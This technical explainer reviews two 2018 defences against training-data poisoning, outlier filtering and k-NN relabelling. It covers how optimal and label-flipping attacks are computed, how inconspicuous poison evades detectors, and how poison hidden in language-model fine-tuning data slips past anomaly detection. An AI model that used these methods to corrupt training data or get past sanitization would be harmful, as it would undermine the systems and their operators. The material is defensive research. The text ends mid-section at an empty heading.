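# Outlier filtering and k-NN relabelling: two 2018 defences against data poisoning from Emil Lupu's group

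## The group, the threat and the two attacks it set out to stop

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone corrupts part of a machine learning model's training set, the examples it learns from, so that the model makes errors. In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London published two defences against it. Both are forms of data sanitization, which removes or corrects suspicious examples before training and leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. The outlier filter discards examples that lie too far from trusted examples of the same class, and k-NN relabelling gives an example the most common label among its k nearest neighbours.

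The outlier filter came first, in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018), a preprint posted on arXiv in February. A preprint on relabelling followed in March. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) presented that work, *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, in September at Nemesis, a workshop on adversarial machine learning at the ECML PKDD conference in Dublin. Springer published it in the proceedings the following February.

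Andrea Paudice, Luis Muñoz-González and Emil Lupu wrote both papers. The outlier paper has a fourth author, András György, of Imperial's electrical engineering department. Lupu leads the college's Resilient Information Systems Security group, and Muñoz-González worked there as a research associate, according to *Machine Learning Under Attack* (2024), a University of Manchester talk notice.

### Learning from data that strangers supply

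A classifier, such as a spam filter, is a program that sorts things into classes. A spam filter represents each email as a list of numbers called features. In Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails that both papers use, a typical feature is 1 if a certain word occurs in the email and 0 if it does not. Each training email also has a label for its class, +1 for spam and −1 for good mail.

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and predicts spam if the total is above zero. Geometrically, each email is a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and the classifier is a flat boundary through that space. Training searches for the weights that minimise a loss, a number that grows as the predictions on the training examples get worse. The user cares about the test error, the share of unseen examples that the trained classifier gets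 wrong.

This procedure doesn't check where the examples came from. Many services retrain on their users' feedback. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of PDFRate, an online tool that looks for malware in PDF files and lets users confirm or dispute its verdicts. A malicious user can degrade the tool by disputing correct verdicts. Researchers also collect malware from deliberately vulnerable machines, where attackers choose what to leave behind. The relabelling paper gives two further examples, sensor networks and labels bought from crowds of unvetted annotators.

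An attacker can make a spam filter block legitimate messages by sending it spam full of words that are common in good mail. When the filter next retrains, it learns to treat those words as signs of spam. The outlier paper takes this example from *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, in which Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested the attack in 2008 on SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. By controlling 1% of the training messages, they made the filter misclassify 36% of good mail. Every attack email was correctly labelled as spam. The 1% figure understates the attacker's share of the training data, because the attack emails were very long. At 2% of the messages, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail together.

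### An attacker who knows almost everything

Both 2018 papers consider only linear binary classifiers, which choose between two classes. In both, the attacker wants to cause as many errors as possible, of any kind, and knows the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the loss it minimises, which the literature calls perfect knowledge. The attacker also has a validation set of separate examples from the same source to measure the damage.

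The authors call these assumptions "unrealistic for practical scenarios" but make them to study the worst case. An attacker who knows less should do no more harm than one with full knowledge, so the worst case should give an upper limit on the harm, which an operator needs in order to guarantee a certain performance. The assumptions are not always far from practice, since an attacker who cannot see the training set may be able to collect similar data and use it to plan the attack.

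In both papers, the attacker targets the learning algorithm without taking the defence into account, so the worst case considered is for an undefended learner. Defending against an adaptive attacker, who designs the poison to pass the defence, is a separate and harder problem.

### The optimal attack

In the attack that the outlier filter was built to stop, the attacker adds new points to the training set and is free to choose their features. The literature calls it optimal because it picks the features that maximise the trained model's error. Written out, it is one optimisation problem inside another:

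$$S_p^* \in \arg\max_{S_p} \; L(S_{val}, w^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^* \in \arg\min_{w} \; L(S_{tr} \cup S_p, \, w)$$

Here $S_{tr}$ is the clean training set, $S_p$ the poison, $S_{val}$ the attacker's validation set, $w$ the classifier's weights and $L$ the loss. The inner problem, on the right, is ordinary training, in which the learner finds the weights that minimise the loss on clean and poisoned points together. In the outer problem, the attacker looks for the poison that makes those weights perform as badly as possible on the validation set. The two problems can't be treated separately, because every change to the poison changes the outcome of training.

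Attackers generally can't find an exact solution, so they approximate one by gradient ascent. In the outlier paper, Paudice and colleagues start with genuine points of one class and give them the label of the other, picking those for which the wrong label produces the largest loss. The labels then stay fixed while the attacker adjusts the features. For one poison point at a time, the attacker trains the classifier, works out which small change to the point's features would raise the validation loss fastest, and makes that change. If this takes a feature outside its permitted range, the attacker resets it to the nearest permitted value. The process stops when another round adds almost nothing to the loss. The result may be only a local maximum, so an attack described as "optimal" may not be the strongest possible.

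The awkward step is finding the uphill direction, since the poison point does not appear in the validation loss at all. It acts only through the weights. The way round this is to notice that when training has finished, the slope of the training loss with respect to the weights is zero, and that it must still be zero after the poison point has moved slightly and the learner has retrained. That condition determines how the weights respond to the features $x_p$ of the poison point:

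$$\frac{\partial w^*}{\partial x_p} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w \, \partial w^{T}}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_p \, \partial w^{T}}$$

The first factor, the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives, measures how far the weights shift in response to a given pull. The second measures how hard a poison point pulls on the weights as it moves. Multiplying the product of the two by the effect of the weights on the validation loss gives the direction of the step.

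*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) introduced this kind of attack, against a widely used type of classifier. On images of handwritten digits, with 100 training examples, a single poison point raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. These were illustrative runs, and results varied a good deal over repeated draws of the data. Each run started from an otherwise unchanged image with a flipped label, so the rise in error during the run came from changing the image's features. In one run, the attack gradually straightened a 7 labelled as a 1 until it resembled a 1.

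The Imperial group began by studying attacks. In their 2017 paper with Biggio and others at the University of Cagliari, Muñoz-González and colleagues set out to remove the matrix inverse that earlier attacks relied on. Computation for the inverse grows with the cube of the number of weights, and the result is accurate only if training has run almost to completion. Both requirements make it impractical for neural networks. Their method, back-gradient optimization, trains for a limited number of steps and then retraces them in reverse, accumulating the derivative without storing the whole history. On Spambase, with 100 training emails, an attacker who controlled 15% of the data raised the error of two linear classifiers up to 30%, and that of a small neural network up to 25%.

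That work also found that poison made for one linear classifier does about as much damage to another. In the outlier paper, the authors relied on this result to test only one linear classifier, expecting the others to behave similarly. The matrix is manageable for that classifier, and they went back to the older formula.

The optimal attack can place a poison point anywhere within the permitted range of each feature. The point need not resemble anything in the genuine data, and the outlier filter relies on that.

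### Flipping labels

Someone paid to label images cannot alter the images. The relabelling paper deals with this more limited attacker, who changes the labels of existing training points and nothing else. With $m$ training points and a budget of $p$ flips, the attacker's plan is a list $u$ of $m$ zeros and ones, containing exactly $p$ ones, where a one means "flip this label". The problem again has two levels:

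$$u^* \in \arg\max_{u \in \{0,1\}^m,\; \|u\|_0 = p} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell\big(w, (x_j, y_j)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad w = \mathcal{A}(S_u)$$

The sum is the average loss over the attacker's $n$ validation points, $S_u$ is the training set after the flips, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the learning algorithm. Gradient ascent can't be applied directly, because a label is either flipped or not and can't be changed in small steps. To be certain of finding the best set of flips, the attacker would have to try every subset of $p$ points.

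Paudice and colleagues replace that search with a greedy one, which takes the best single flip available at each stage:

1. Flip one label, retrain the classifier, record the validation loss and put the label back. Do the same for every point not yet flipped.
2. Keep the flip that gave the highest loss.
3. Repeat, with the earlier flips in place, until the budget runs out.

Suppose the attacker wants to flip 20 of 100 labels, the largest attack in the paper's experiments. The greedy search needs 100 retrainings in the first round, 99 in the second and 81 in the twentieth, or 1,810 in all. An exhaustive search needs one for each way to choose 20 points out of 100, or about 5.4 × 10²⁰. At a thousand retrainings a second, the greedy search would finish in under two seconds and the exhaustive one in about 17 billion years.

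Because the greedy attacker never reconsiders a flip, it may miss two flips that do little harm separately but a lot together. The result is therefore a lower bound on the harm label flipping can do. The attack is still strong. Flipping 20 labels multiplied an undefended classifier's error by between 2.8 and 6 on the three data sets in the paper. The set-up does favour the attacker in one way, by allowing them to flip any label in the training set, whereas a real annotator can corrupt only the labels of the items they are given. The method also needs far more computation as the training set grows. Flipping a fifth of 10,000 labels would take about 18 million retrainings, each on a hundred times as much data.

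### What earlier defences asked for

The most direct way to find a harmful example is to train with and without it and compare the results. Nelson and colleagues proposed this in 2008 under the name Reject On Negative Impact. To judge an email, they drew 20 other emails for training and 50 for validation, trained the filter with and without the email, and counted the change in mistakes, averaging over five draws. In a preliminary test, the method caught every email stuffed with dictionary words and raised no false alarms. The weakest of those attacks reduced the number of good validation emails classified correctly by 6.8 on average, while the most harmful ordinary spam email reduced it by 4.4. The method failed against attacks on one particular future message, because the damage did not show up in the emails already at hand.

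Both 2018 papers object to the amount of computation, because the defender must retrain and re-evaluate the model for every example. This takes little time for SpamBayes, which learns by counting words, with samples of 20 emails, but much longer when training is a long optimisation over a large data set. The outlier paper adds that the comparison can mislead when there are few examples relative to the number of features.

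Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, found a way to avoid the retraining. An influence function estimates how the model would change if one training point were missing, using the same inverse matrix as the optimal attack. They note that poisoning by this route is mathematically equivalent to the attack of Biggio and colleagues. To test influence functions as a defence, they flipped a random 10% of the labels in a spam data set with 4,147 training emails, ranked the emails by influence, and simulated a reviewer who checked them in that order and corrected the wrong labels. The reviewer repaired the data with fewer checks than when working at random or starting from the emails with the highest training loss. But the method only ranks the emails, so a person still has to check them. Random flips are also a milder test than flips chosen by an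 attacker.

Another line of work makes the learning algorithm itself resistant to poisoning. *Robust Logistic Regression and Classification* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2014) first discards examples with very large feature values. It then fits the weights to the correlation between labels and predictions, trimmed so that a few extreme examples cannot dominate it. The paper proves an error bound that, in the noiseless case, remains informative with up to 36% of the examples corrupted. However, the defender has to supply an upper limit on the number of corrupted examples, which defenders seldom know. According to the outlier paper, a wrong guess hurts performance considerably, most of all when there is no attack.

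The outlier paper also criticises the method for assuming that the corrupted points are independent and identically distributed. This criticism seems mistaken, because Feng and colleagues say that they assume nothing about the outliers, and their assumptions concern the clean data. The relabelling paper, a month later, describes the method correctly.

The Imperial group wanted a defence that would run before training, work with any learning algorithm, and require neither retraining for each example nor an estimate of how much of the data was bad. Both of their methods meet these requirements, but they need a small amount of trusted data that the defender has checked and the attacker cannot alter. The outlier filter uses this data to learn what genuine examples look like, and k-NN relabelling uses it to choose the number of neighbours.

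## Discarding points that lie far from trusted examples

The optimal attack tends to push poison far from the genuine data because of the way the classifier learns. Paudice and colleagues attack a linear classifier that minimises the average squared difference between its output, $w^{T}x + b$, and the label. The classifier is a form of lasso, which means that training also adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute weights, to push the weights of unhelpful features to zero. Under the squared loss, a poison point $x_p$ with label $y_p$ pulls on the weights in proportion to

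$$(w^{T}x_p + b - y_p)\,x_p$$

Both factors grow as the point moves outwards on the wrong side of the boundary, so doubling its distance roughly quadruples its influence. An attacker who can add only a few points will usually want each one as far out as the permitted range allows.

Paudice and colleagues give an example with two features. They drew 25 training points per class from two round Gaussian clouds, centred at (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0) with a variance of 0.6 in each direction. The attacker could add one point anywhere in the square from −4 to 4 on both axes. The validation loss rises as this point moves away from the genuine data, so gradient ascent moves it outward until only the edge of the square stops it, and the class boundary shifts markedly. Every position on the edge is at least 2.5 units from both centres, and a genuine point lands that far from its own centre only about once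 in 180 draws.

A second group reached the same conclusion in the same month. In *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018), Frederickson, Moore and colleagues tested a poisoning attack on lasso. The attack, which Paudice and colleagues also adapted, was introduced by Xiao, Biggio and colleagues in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (2015), where 20% poison raised lasso's error from 2% to 20%. Frederickson and colleagues mixed two of the attack's poison points with 40 genuine points from Spambase, then did the same with data on credit applications and on votes in Congress. Three of their four outlier detectors ranked the poison as the most unusual points on all three data sets. These small tests overlap with the Imperial group's, which also used Spambase and two of the same detectors, but the credit and voting data extend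 the finding beyond spam.

### How the filter works

The filter needs trusted data from both classes and works in four steps:

1. Split the trusted data by label.
2. Fit an outlier detector to each class. The detector gives any point a score, $q(x)$, which is higher for points that look less like that class.
3. Score the trusted points of each class and set a threshold at the retention percentile, α, of their scores. If α is 99, about 99% of the trusted points fall at or below the threshold.
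4. When untrusted data arrive, score each point with the detector for the class on its label, and discard it if the score is above that class's threshold.

The classifier then trains on whatever is left. Each class needs its own detector because a spam email labelled "good" may look ordinary next to other spam and stand out only when compared with good mail.

A smaller percentile gives a lower threshold, which discards more points, both genuine and poisoned, and so catches at least as much poison. The paper's account of how to choose α therefore seems to be the wrong way round, since it says that a small percentile loses genuine points and also "decreases the accuracy to detect poisoning points". That is right only if "accuracy" means the share of discarded points that really are poison.

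### Five ways to measure oddness

Paudice and colleagues compared five detectors. Sugiyama and Borgwardt (2013), in *Rapid Distance-Based Outlier Detection via Sampling*, had already set out all five in a common notation, and one of them is their own invention. In the filter, the detectors work as follows:

- K-th neighbour distance is the distance from a point to its fifth nearest trusted example.
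- Repeated sampling also uses the fifth nearest example, but looks for it among only 20 trusted examples, drawn afresh for every point.
- One-time sampling draws 20 trusted examples once and takes the distance to the nearest.
- A one-class support vector machine finds the flat boundary that separates the trusted examples from the origin by the widest margin. A point scores higher the further it lies on the origin's side.
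- Local outlier factor compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are.

Local outlier factor is the most elaborate of these. It first estimates a density for each point,

$$\rho(x) = \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x' \in N_k(x)} \max\{d_k(x'),\, d(x,x')\}\right)^{-1}$$

where $N_k(x)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of $x$, $d(x,x')$ is the distance to one of them, and $d_k(x')$ is the distance from that neighbour to its own $k$-th neighbour. The score is the average density of the neighbours divided by the density of the point. A score near 1 means that the point sits in a region about as crowded as its neighbours' regions. This allows for classes that are tightly packed in one place and spread out in another, but it takes far more computation than the sampling methods.

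### Results against the optimal attack

The first test used Spambase with 54 features per email, each reduced to 0 or 1. Each of ten random splits had 200 emails for training, 200 as trusted data and 400 for the attacker's validation set, with the rest used for testing. The second test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the classifier had to tell 1s from 7s. Each image has 784 pixels, and the training and trusted sets had 800 images each. Poison percentages are relative to the clean training set, so "20%" on Spambase means 40 extra emails, or a sixth of the resulting set.

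The table gives the average test error with the retention percentile at 99.

| Detector | Spambase, no poison | Spambase, 20% poison | MNIST, no poison | MNIST, 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.112 | 0.195 | 0.037 | 0.391 |
| K-th neighbour distance | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0.039 | 0.070 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.113 | 0.120 | 0.038 | 0.071 |
| One-time sampling | 0.113 | 0.116 | 0.039 | 0.070 |
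| One-class support vector machine | 0.114 | 0.137 | 0.039 | 0.078 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.041 | 0.079 |

On Spambase the filter undoes nearly all the damage. With k-th neighbour distance or local outlier factor, the error is the same to three decimal places at every level of poison from 0% to 20%, which suggests that these detectors removed every poison point. The one-class support vector machine does worst, probably because its weights can't be negative when all the features are 0 or 1. Adding words to an email therefore never makes it look odder, so a poison email with many words can pass the filter.

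The filter only partly restores accuracy on MNIST. At 20% poison, it removes about nine-tenths of the added error, but the remaining error is still nearly twice the clean error. At 5% poison, k-th neighbour distance lowers the error from 0.087 to 0.062, half of the way back to the clean error of 0.037. The results don't include how much poison the filter caught, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error comes from poison that got through.

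The undefended error on MNIST is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.160 over the ten splits. The authors attribute this to how they set λ, the strength of the penalty on the weights. They chose λ with the poison at its starting positions and used the same value for every amount of poison. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the group, found that holding λ constant makes classifiers look more fragile than they are. If the defender instead tunes λ on a small trusted set, its value rises with the amount of poison and reduces the attack's effect. Tuning λ on the trusted data might therefore provide some of the benefit credited to the filter on MNIST, without any filtering.

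Local outlier factor has the lowest error on Spambase and the highest on MNIST. The authors think this is because density is hard to estimate in many dimensions, and MNIST has 784, with only about 400 trusted images per class. The evidence for a real difference is weaker than the ranking implies. On Spambase, its error is only 0.003 lower than that of k-th neighbour distance, well within the variation between splits. On MNIST, its error is almost the same as the one-class support vector machine's at the 99th percentile, and is clearly higher only at lower percentiles, such as the 90th, where it is 0.155. Since a lower threshold can't let more poison through, the extra error presumably comes from discarding genuine images, which gives any surviving poison more weight.

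Sugiyama and Borgwardt's own comparison gives the explanation mixed support. They tested how well seven detectors could find members of one class among those of another. Local outlier factor ranked first on a data set with 649 features, second to last on one with 617, and last on Spambase, where the task was to pick out spam from good mail. This suggests that the number of dimensions matters less than how the outliers differ from the other points.

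### Flipped labels are harder to catch

Paudice and colleagues also tested the filter against label flipping, using one-time sampling with the percentile at 99. The attacker either flips labels at random or, in the informed version, first trains a classifier on the clean data and then flips the labels that would give the largest squared error. The optimal attack picks its starting points in much the same way, so informed flipping is close to an optimal attack that stops before it changes any features.

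For comparison, they tested a method designed for wrong labels, which Natarajan and colleagues had published in 2013. It keeps all the data and changes the loss. If $\rho_{+1}$ and $\rho_{-1}$ are the shares of positive and negative labels that have been flipped, the corrected loss for a prediction $t$ and a recorded label $y$ is

$$\tilde{\ell}(t,y) = \frac{(1-\rho_{-y})\,\ell(t,y) - \rho_{y}\,\ell(t,-y)}{1-\rho_{+1}-\rho_{-1}}$$

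With a fifth of the labels flipped in each class, the corrected loss is 1.33 times the loss for the recorded label minus 0.33 times the loss for the opposite one. Averaged over random flips, it equals the loss on the true labels. But *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) points out that most methods of this kind need to know the flip rates. Paudice and colleagues estimated them by cross-validation from five candidate values between 0 and 0.2. The guarantee also doesn't cover informed flips, because it assumes that flips are random within each class.

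On MNIST, both defences reduced the damage from informed flips. The corrected loss even beat the ordinary classifier on clean data. The authors say this is because it removes harmful examples, but that can't be quite right, since the method only changes how each label counts. On Spambase, neither defence helped much against informed flips, although the error rose more gradually with the filter.

When 20% of the Spambase labels were flipped at random, the error was 0.180 without a defence and 0.149 with the filter, so the filter undid a little under half of the damage. Against the same amount of poison from the optimal attack, the filter reduced the error from 0.195 to 0.116. An attacker facing this filter would therefore do more harm by flipping labels at random than by running the optimal attack. The corrected loss gave a higher error on the random flips than no defence did.

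This is because an email with a flipped label still has the features of a real email. It looks odd only as far as spam differs from good mail, and on Spambase the two overlap enough that an undefended classifier misclassifies 11% of clean emails. The 1s and 7s are easier to tell apart, so a 7 labelled as a 1 is further from the trusted 1s.

The paper concludes from these results that attackers face a trade-off between damage and detectability. The optimal attack ignores detectability, so it does the most damage to a learner with no filter but is also the easiest to filter out. A worst-case analysis should therefore cover the whole system, including any data cleaning, and not just the learning algorithm. Frederickson and colleagues describe the same trade-off in terms of the range the attacker allows for each feature. Poison kept well inside the range of the genuine data is hard to spot but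 weak, and it becomes stronger and more conspicuous as the allowed range widens. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is often better for the attacker to add more points and make each one less extreme, because a defender who notices an attack may throw away the whole training set.

Inconspicuous poison also defeats outlier detection in much newer systems. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three text anomaly detectors on language-model fine-tuning data containing poison written to resemble ordinary instruction-response pairs. Each detector was set to flag 2% of the examples, in line with the share of poison in the data, but most configurations caught none of the poison.

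### How much depends on the trusted data

Paudice and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who can alter the trusted data can also poison the detector. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) measured how much this matters for a simpler filter, which discards points far from the centre of their class. They also used the 1s and 7s from MNIST, with 30% poison. When the filter knew the true centres, none of their attacks pushed the error above 4%. When it had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, the attacker could shift them and raise the error to 40%.

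Even slight contamination of the trusted set can weaken a defence. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested this by adding poison to the trusted sets of five later defences. One of these, a detector of poisoned images, caught 99.95% of the poison when all 100 of its trusted images were clean, but only 3.11% when one was poisoned. Other defences were less affected. A training method for noisy labels lost only nine points of accuracy when 20 of its 100 trusted labels were wrong. People who check the data by hand are good at spotting wrong labels, but hardly better than chance when the attacker has altered only the features. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 48 professional annotators in that study missed more than 86% of such poison.

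None of those five defences is a distance-based filter like the Imperial group's, which has its own weakness at high retention percentiles. Only about 80 of 200 trusted emails from Spambase will be spam. With fewer than 100 scores, the 99th percentile is the highest score, so one very odd email among the trusted spam would set the threshold for the whole class. At the 90th percentile, it would take about nine such emails to set the threshold.

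The experiments also use a trusted set as large as the training set it protects, although Lupu's group writes that curating "a small fraction of the data can be achievable". Han and colleagues list later defences that assume between 100 and 1,000 verified examples, and one that assumes a fifth of the training set. They consider verifying even hundreds of examples often impractical, because someone has to examine each one closely.

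With that much trusted data, the defender could train on it alone and ignore the rest, an option Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) point out in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. Paudice and colleagues don't report this baseline, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The trusted set and the training set are random samples of the same size from the same source, so a classifier trained on either should do about equally well when both are clean. Its error would be about 0.112 on Spambase, level with the best filtered result, and about 0.037 on MNIST, roughly half the best filtered result at 20% poison. The experiments therefore show that the filter can find optimal poison, but not that a defender with this much trusted data gains anything by using the filter.

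The filter would be more useful where the untrusted data far outnumber the trusted, as in a service that retrains on feedback from its users. The experiments don't test this case, but some results suggest that the scoring would still work. One-time sampling compares each point with just 20 trusted examples of its class, and it did almost as well as k-th neighbour distance. When Sugiyama and Borgwardt varied the sample size from 5 to 1,000, the method's average performance changed by less than 2%. Muhr and Affenzeller, in *Little data is often enough for distance-based outlier detection*, also found that a tiny fraction of the data was often sufficient. Setting the threshold takes more trusted data, since 20 scores are too few to estimate a 99th percentile reliably, and Paudice and colleagues used the whole trusted set to set theirs.

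A small trusted set may also fail to cover all the genuine data. Paudice and colleagues consider systems that retrain because their data change over time, but a filter fitted to last year's spam may discard this year's spam along with the poison. Frederickson and colleagues warn that sensitive outlier detection makes a classifier cope less well with such changes. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang leave open whether a small trusted set can defeat attackers without losing genuine points that don't resemble it. The 2018 experiments could not have revealed this problem, because the trusted data and the new data were drawn at random from the same fixed collection.

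## Replacing suspicious labels with the neighbours' majority label

An attacker who can only flip labels does the most damage with points that the classifier would otherwise get right by a wide margin. In the relabelling paper, the classifier minimises the hinge loss,

$$\ell(w, (x,y)) = \max\{0,\; 1 - y\,w^{T}x\}$$

where $w^{T}x$ is the classifier's output for the point and $y$ is the label. A spam email with an output of 3 is far from the boundary, which lies at 0, and has no loss. If the attacker flips its label, the loss jumps to 4, and training shifts the boundary to reduce it. An email with an output of 0.1 has a loss of 0.9 under its true label and 1.1 under the wrong one, so flipping it achieves little. One of the attacks in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2022) likewise favours points that the clean model classifies reliably.

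Paudice and colleagues saw that this preference makes the flipped labels detectable. An email deep inside the spam region is surrounded mostly by spam, most of it still correctly labelled, so the neighbouring labels show what the flipped one should be. The researchers expected their greedy attack to choose such points, but they didn't report where the points it flipped were.

### The algorithm

The defence handles each training point in the same way:

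1. Find its k nearest neighbours among the other training points, by Euclidean distance.
2. Find the most common label among those neighbours and the share of them that have it.
3. If the share is at least the confidence threshold, η, give the point that label. Otherwise leave its label alone.

The threshold can be anything from 0.5 to 1. With 10 neighbours and a threshold of 0.8, an email labelled "good" becomes "spam" if at least eight of its neighbours have the spam label.

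The outlier filter compares new points with trusted examples, but relabelling takes its neighbours from the untrusted training set, so some of the labels it counts may be false. Relabelling uses the trusted data only to choose k.

*Study of sampling methods in sentiment analysis of imbalanced data* (2021) traces the idea to Wilson, who in 1972 proposed removing every training point whose label differs from the majority label of its neighbours, a method called edited nearest neighbours. In 1976 Tomek proposed repeating the removal until no such points remain. Paudice and colleagues relabel these points instead of removing them.

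Relabelling can recover more data than filtering, but its mistakes do more harm. If an attacker flips 20 of 100 labels, a perfect filter leaves 80 correctly labelled examples, while perfect relabelling leaves 100. But a filter that wrongly discards a genuine point loses only that example, whereas wrongly relabelling the point turns it into a mislabelled one, much as the attacker would.

Paudice and colleagues also allow the defender to repeat the procedure until no label changes. Repeated relabelling may never stop, unlike repeated deletion, which must stop because the data set shrinks each time. With k = 1, two points with opposite labels that are each other's nearest neighbour would swap labels on every pass, if all labels change together as the paper's pseudocode implies. Paudice and colleagues don't say whether their experiments used more than one pass.

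### At a threshold of 0.5, every label goes to a vote

The main experiments set the threshold at 0.5. With two classes, the more common label always has at least half of the neighbours, so the condition in step 3 always holds. The defence therefore replaces every label in the training set, not just the suspicious ones, with the neighbours' majority label, though the paper doesn't point this out. A point's original label has no effect on its own new label and is used only as a vote on other points' labels.

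In this setting, the linear classifier is trained to reproduce the predictions of a k-nearest-neighbour classifier. Its accuracy therefore depends on how well the neighbours predict the true label, even when there is no attack. If k is even, the vote can tie. A five–five split among 10 neighbours meets the threshold without producing a majority, and the paper gives no rule for ties. With more than two classes, a threshold of 0.5 leaves a label unchanged when the most common label among the neighbours has less than half of the votes.

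### When a vote outnumbers the flips

A simple calculation shows why voting can help. It is an illustration and not a result from the paper. Suppose that all the points in a region truly belong to one class and that each label has been flipped independently with probability $q$. For an odd number of neighbours, the vote is wrong if more than half of them have flipped labels, which happens with probability

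$$\sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j} q^{j}(1-q)^{k-j}$$

| Neighbours | Vote wrong, 20% flipped | Vote wrong, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 31.7% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 24.7% |

When 20% of labels are flipped, a majority vote among 11 neighbours cuts the share of wrong labels to about 1.2%. The vote helps much less at 40%, a rate an attacker can reach within one class without flipping more labels. If the two classes are the same size, an attacker who takes all the flips from one class mislabels 40% of it.

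Gao, Yang and Zhou (2016), in *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor to Random Noisy Labels*, worked out the theory for random flips, including regions where the classes mix. Let $p(x)$ be the true chance that a point at $x$ is positive, and let $\tau_+$ and $\tau_-$ be the chances that a positive and a negative label get flipped. The chance of seeing a positive label at $x$ is then

$$\hat{p}(x) = (1 - \tau_+ - \tau_-)\,p(x) + \tau_-$$

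If the two flip rates are equal and below one half, $\hat{p}(x)$ is above one half exactly when $p(x)$ is. The flips narrow majorities but don't reverse them, and with enough data and a large enough k, the vote approaches the best achievable accuracy. With a single neighbour, the error stays at or above the flip rate however much data there is.

Unequal flip rates can reverse a majority. If 40% of spam labels become "good" and no good labels change, $\hat{p}(x)$ is 0.6 times $p(x)$. Wherever the true chance of spam is between 50% and 83%, most labels are then "good", and adding neighbours makes the vote more likely to be wrong. Gao and colleagues propose estimating the two flip rates and correcting the vote in one direction, but their guarantees cover random flips, not flips chosen by an attacker.

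The calculation in the table also depends on the flips being scattered. Seven flipped points that are closer to one another than to any other point would keep their wrong labels in a vote of 11 neighbours, because the other six form a majority of each point's neighbours. Genuine points nearby could also lose their correct labels. Voting makes nearest-neighbour methods fairly robust to accidental errors, but *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning* (2023) gives an algorithm, with provable guarantees, for choosing flips that mislead them.

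### Results on three data sets

Paudice and colleagues tested the defence against their greedy attack on three data sets: BreastCancer, with 569 examples of 30 features each; MNIST, again limited to 1s and 7s; and Spambase, with 4,100 emails after removing duplicates. They split each data set at random ten times, using 100 points to train the classifier, 100 for validation and the rest for testing. They set the threshold at 0.5 and chose k by its performance on the validation points.

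With 20% of the labels flipped and no defence, the average test error was 2.8 times the clean error on BreastCancer, 6.0 times on MNIST and 4.5 times on Spambase. These multiples depend partly on how low the clean error was. If the clean error on Spambase was close to the 11% in the outlier paper, the error with flipped labels was about 50%, no better than random guessing.

With relabelling, the error when 20% of labels were flipped was similar to the error with no flips on BreastCancer and Spambase, and very slightly higher on MNIST. On Spambase, by contrast, the outlier filter had undone less than half of the damage from random flips. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because the outlier paper used a different loss, a different attack and twice as many training emails. But relabelling undid nearly all the damage from an attack designed to do more harm than random flips.

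Relabelling slightly raised the error when there was no attack. The authors think this is because it gives some genuine points the wrong label, which is to be expected when a vote replaces every label. They consider the loss acceptable given the added security. They don't report how many flipped labels the defence corrected or how many genuine labels it made wrong, so the results show that the final classifier recovered but not how accurate its training labels were.

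The authors also varied each setting in turn on BreastCancer. With the threshold at 0.5, a larger k worked better when many labels were flipped, and the error rose more gradually as flips were added. A smaller k was slightly better with few or no flips. This fits the trade-off in the vote. A larger k can outvote more flipped labels, but it also includes more distant points, which may belong to the other class, and with only 100 training points, 10 neighbours are already a tenth of the data.

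The threshold mattered more than k. With k at 10, higher thresholds made the defence less effective, while lower ones lost slightly more accuracy when there was no attack. Higher thresholds were probably less effective because they left many flipped labels uncorrected. In the independent-flip illustration, with 20% of labels flipped in a region of one true class, a flipped point has at least six correctly labelled neighbours out of 10 about 97% of the time, at least eight 68% of the time, and all 10 only 11% of the time.

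### Choosing k needs trusted data

The best k depends on how many labels the attacker has flipped, which the defender doesn't know. The defender therefore relabels the training set with several values of k, trains a classifier each time, and keeps the value with the lowest error on the trusted validation set. Paudice and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that such a set is available, because an operator can check a small amount of data before deploying a system.

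In the experiments, however, the trusted set was as large as the training set, so a defender could train on the trusted points alone, an alternative that was again not tested. Relabelling might be more useful where the untrusted data are far more plentiful, since the trusted data are needed only to choose k. But a very small trusted set would make that choice unreliable. Even with 100 points, one extra mistake changes the measured error by one percentage point, which may be more than the difference in error between two values of k.

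It is also unclear whether the attacker and the defender used separate validation data. Both need some, and the authors say that the attacker has no access to the defender's, but they describe only one validation set per split. If both used it, the defender was choosing k on the same points that the attack was designed to make the classifier get wrong. The damage would then be unusually easy to see, and k would be easier to choose than in practice.

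### Mistakes may fall on one class

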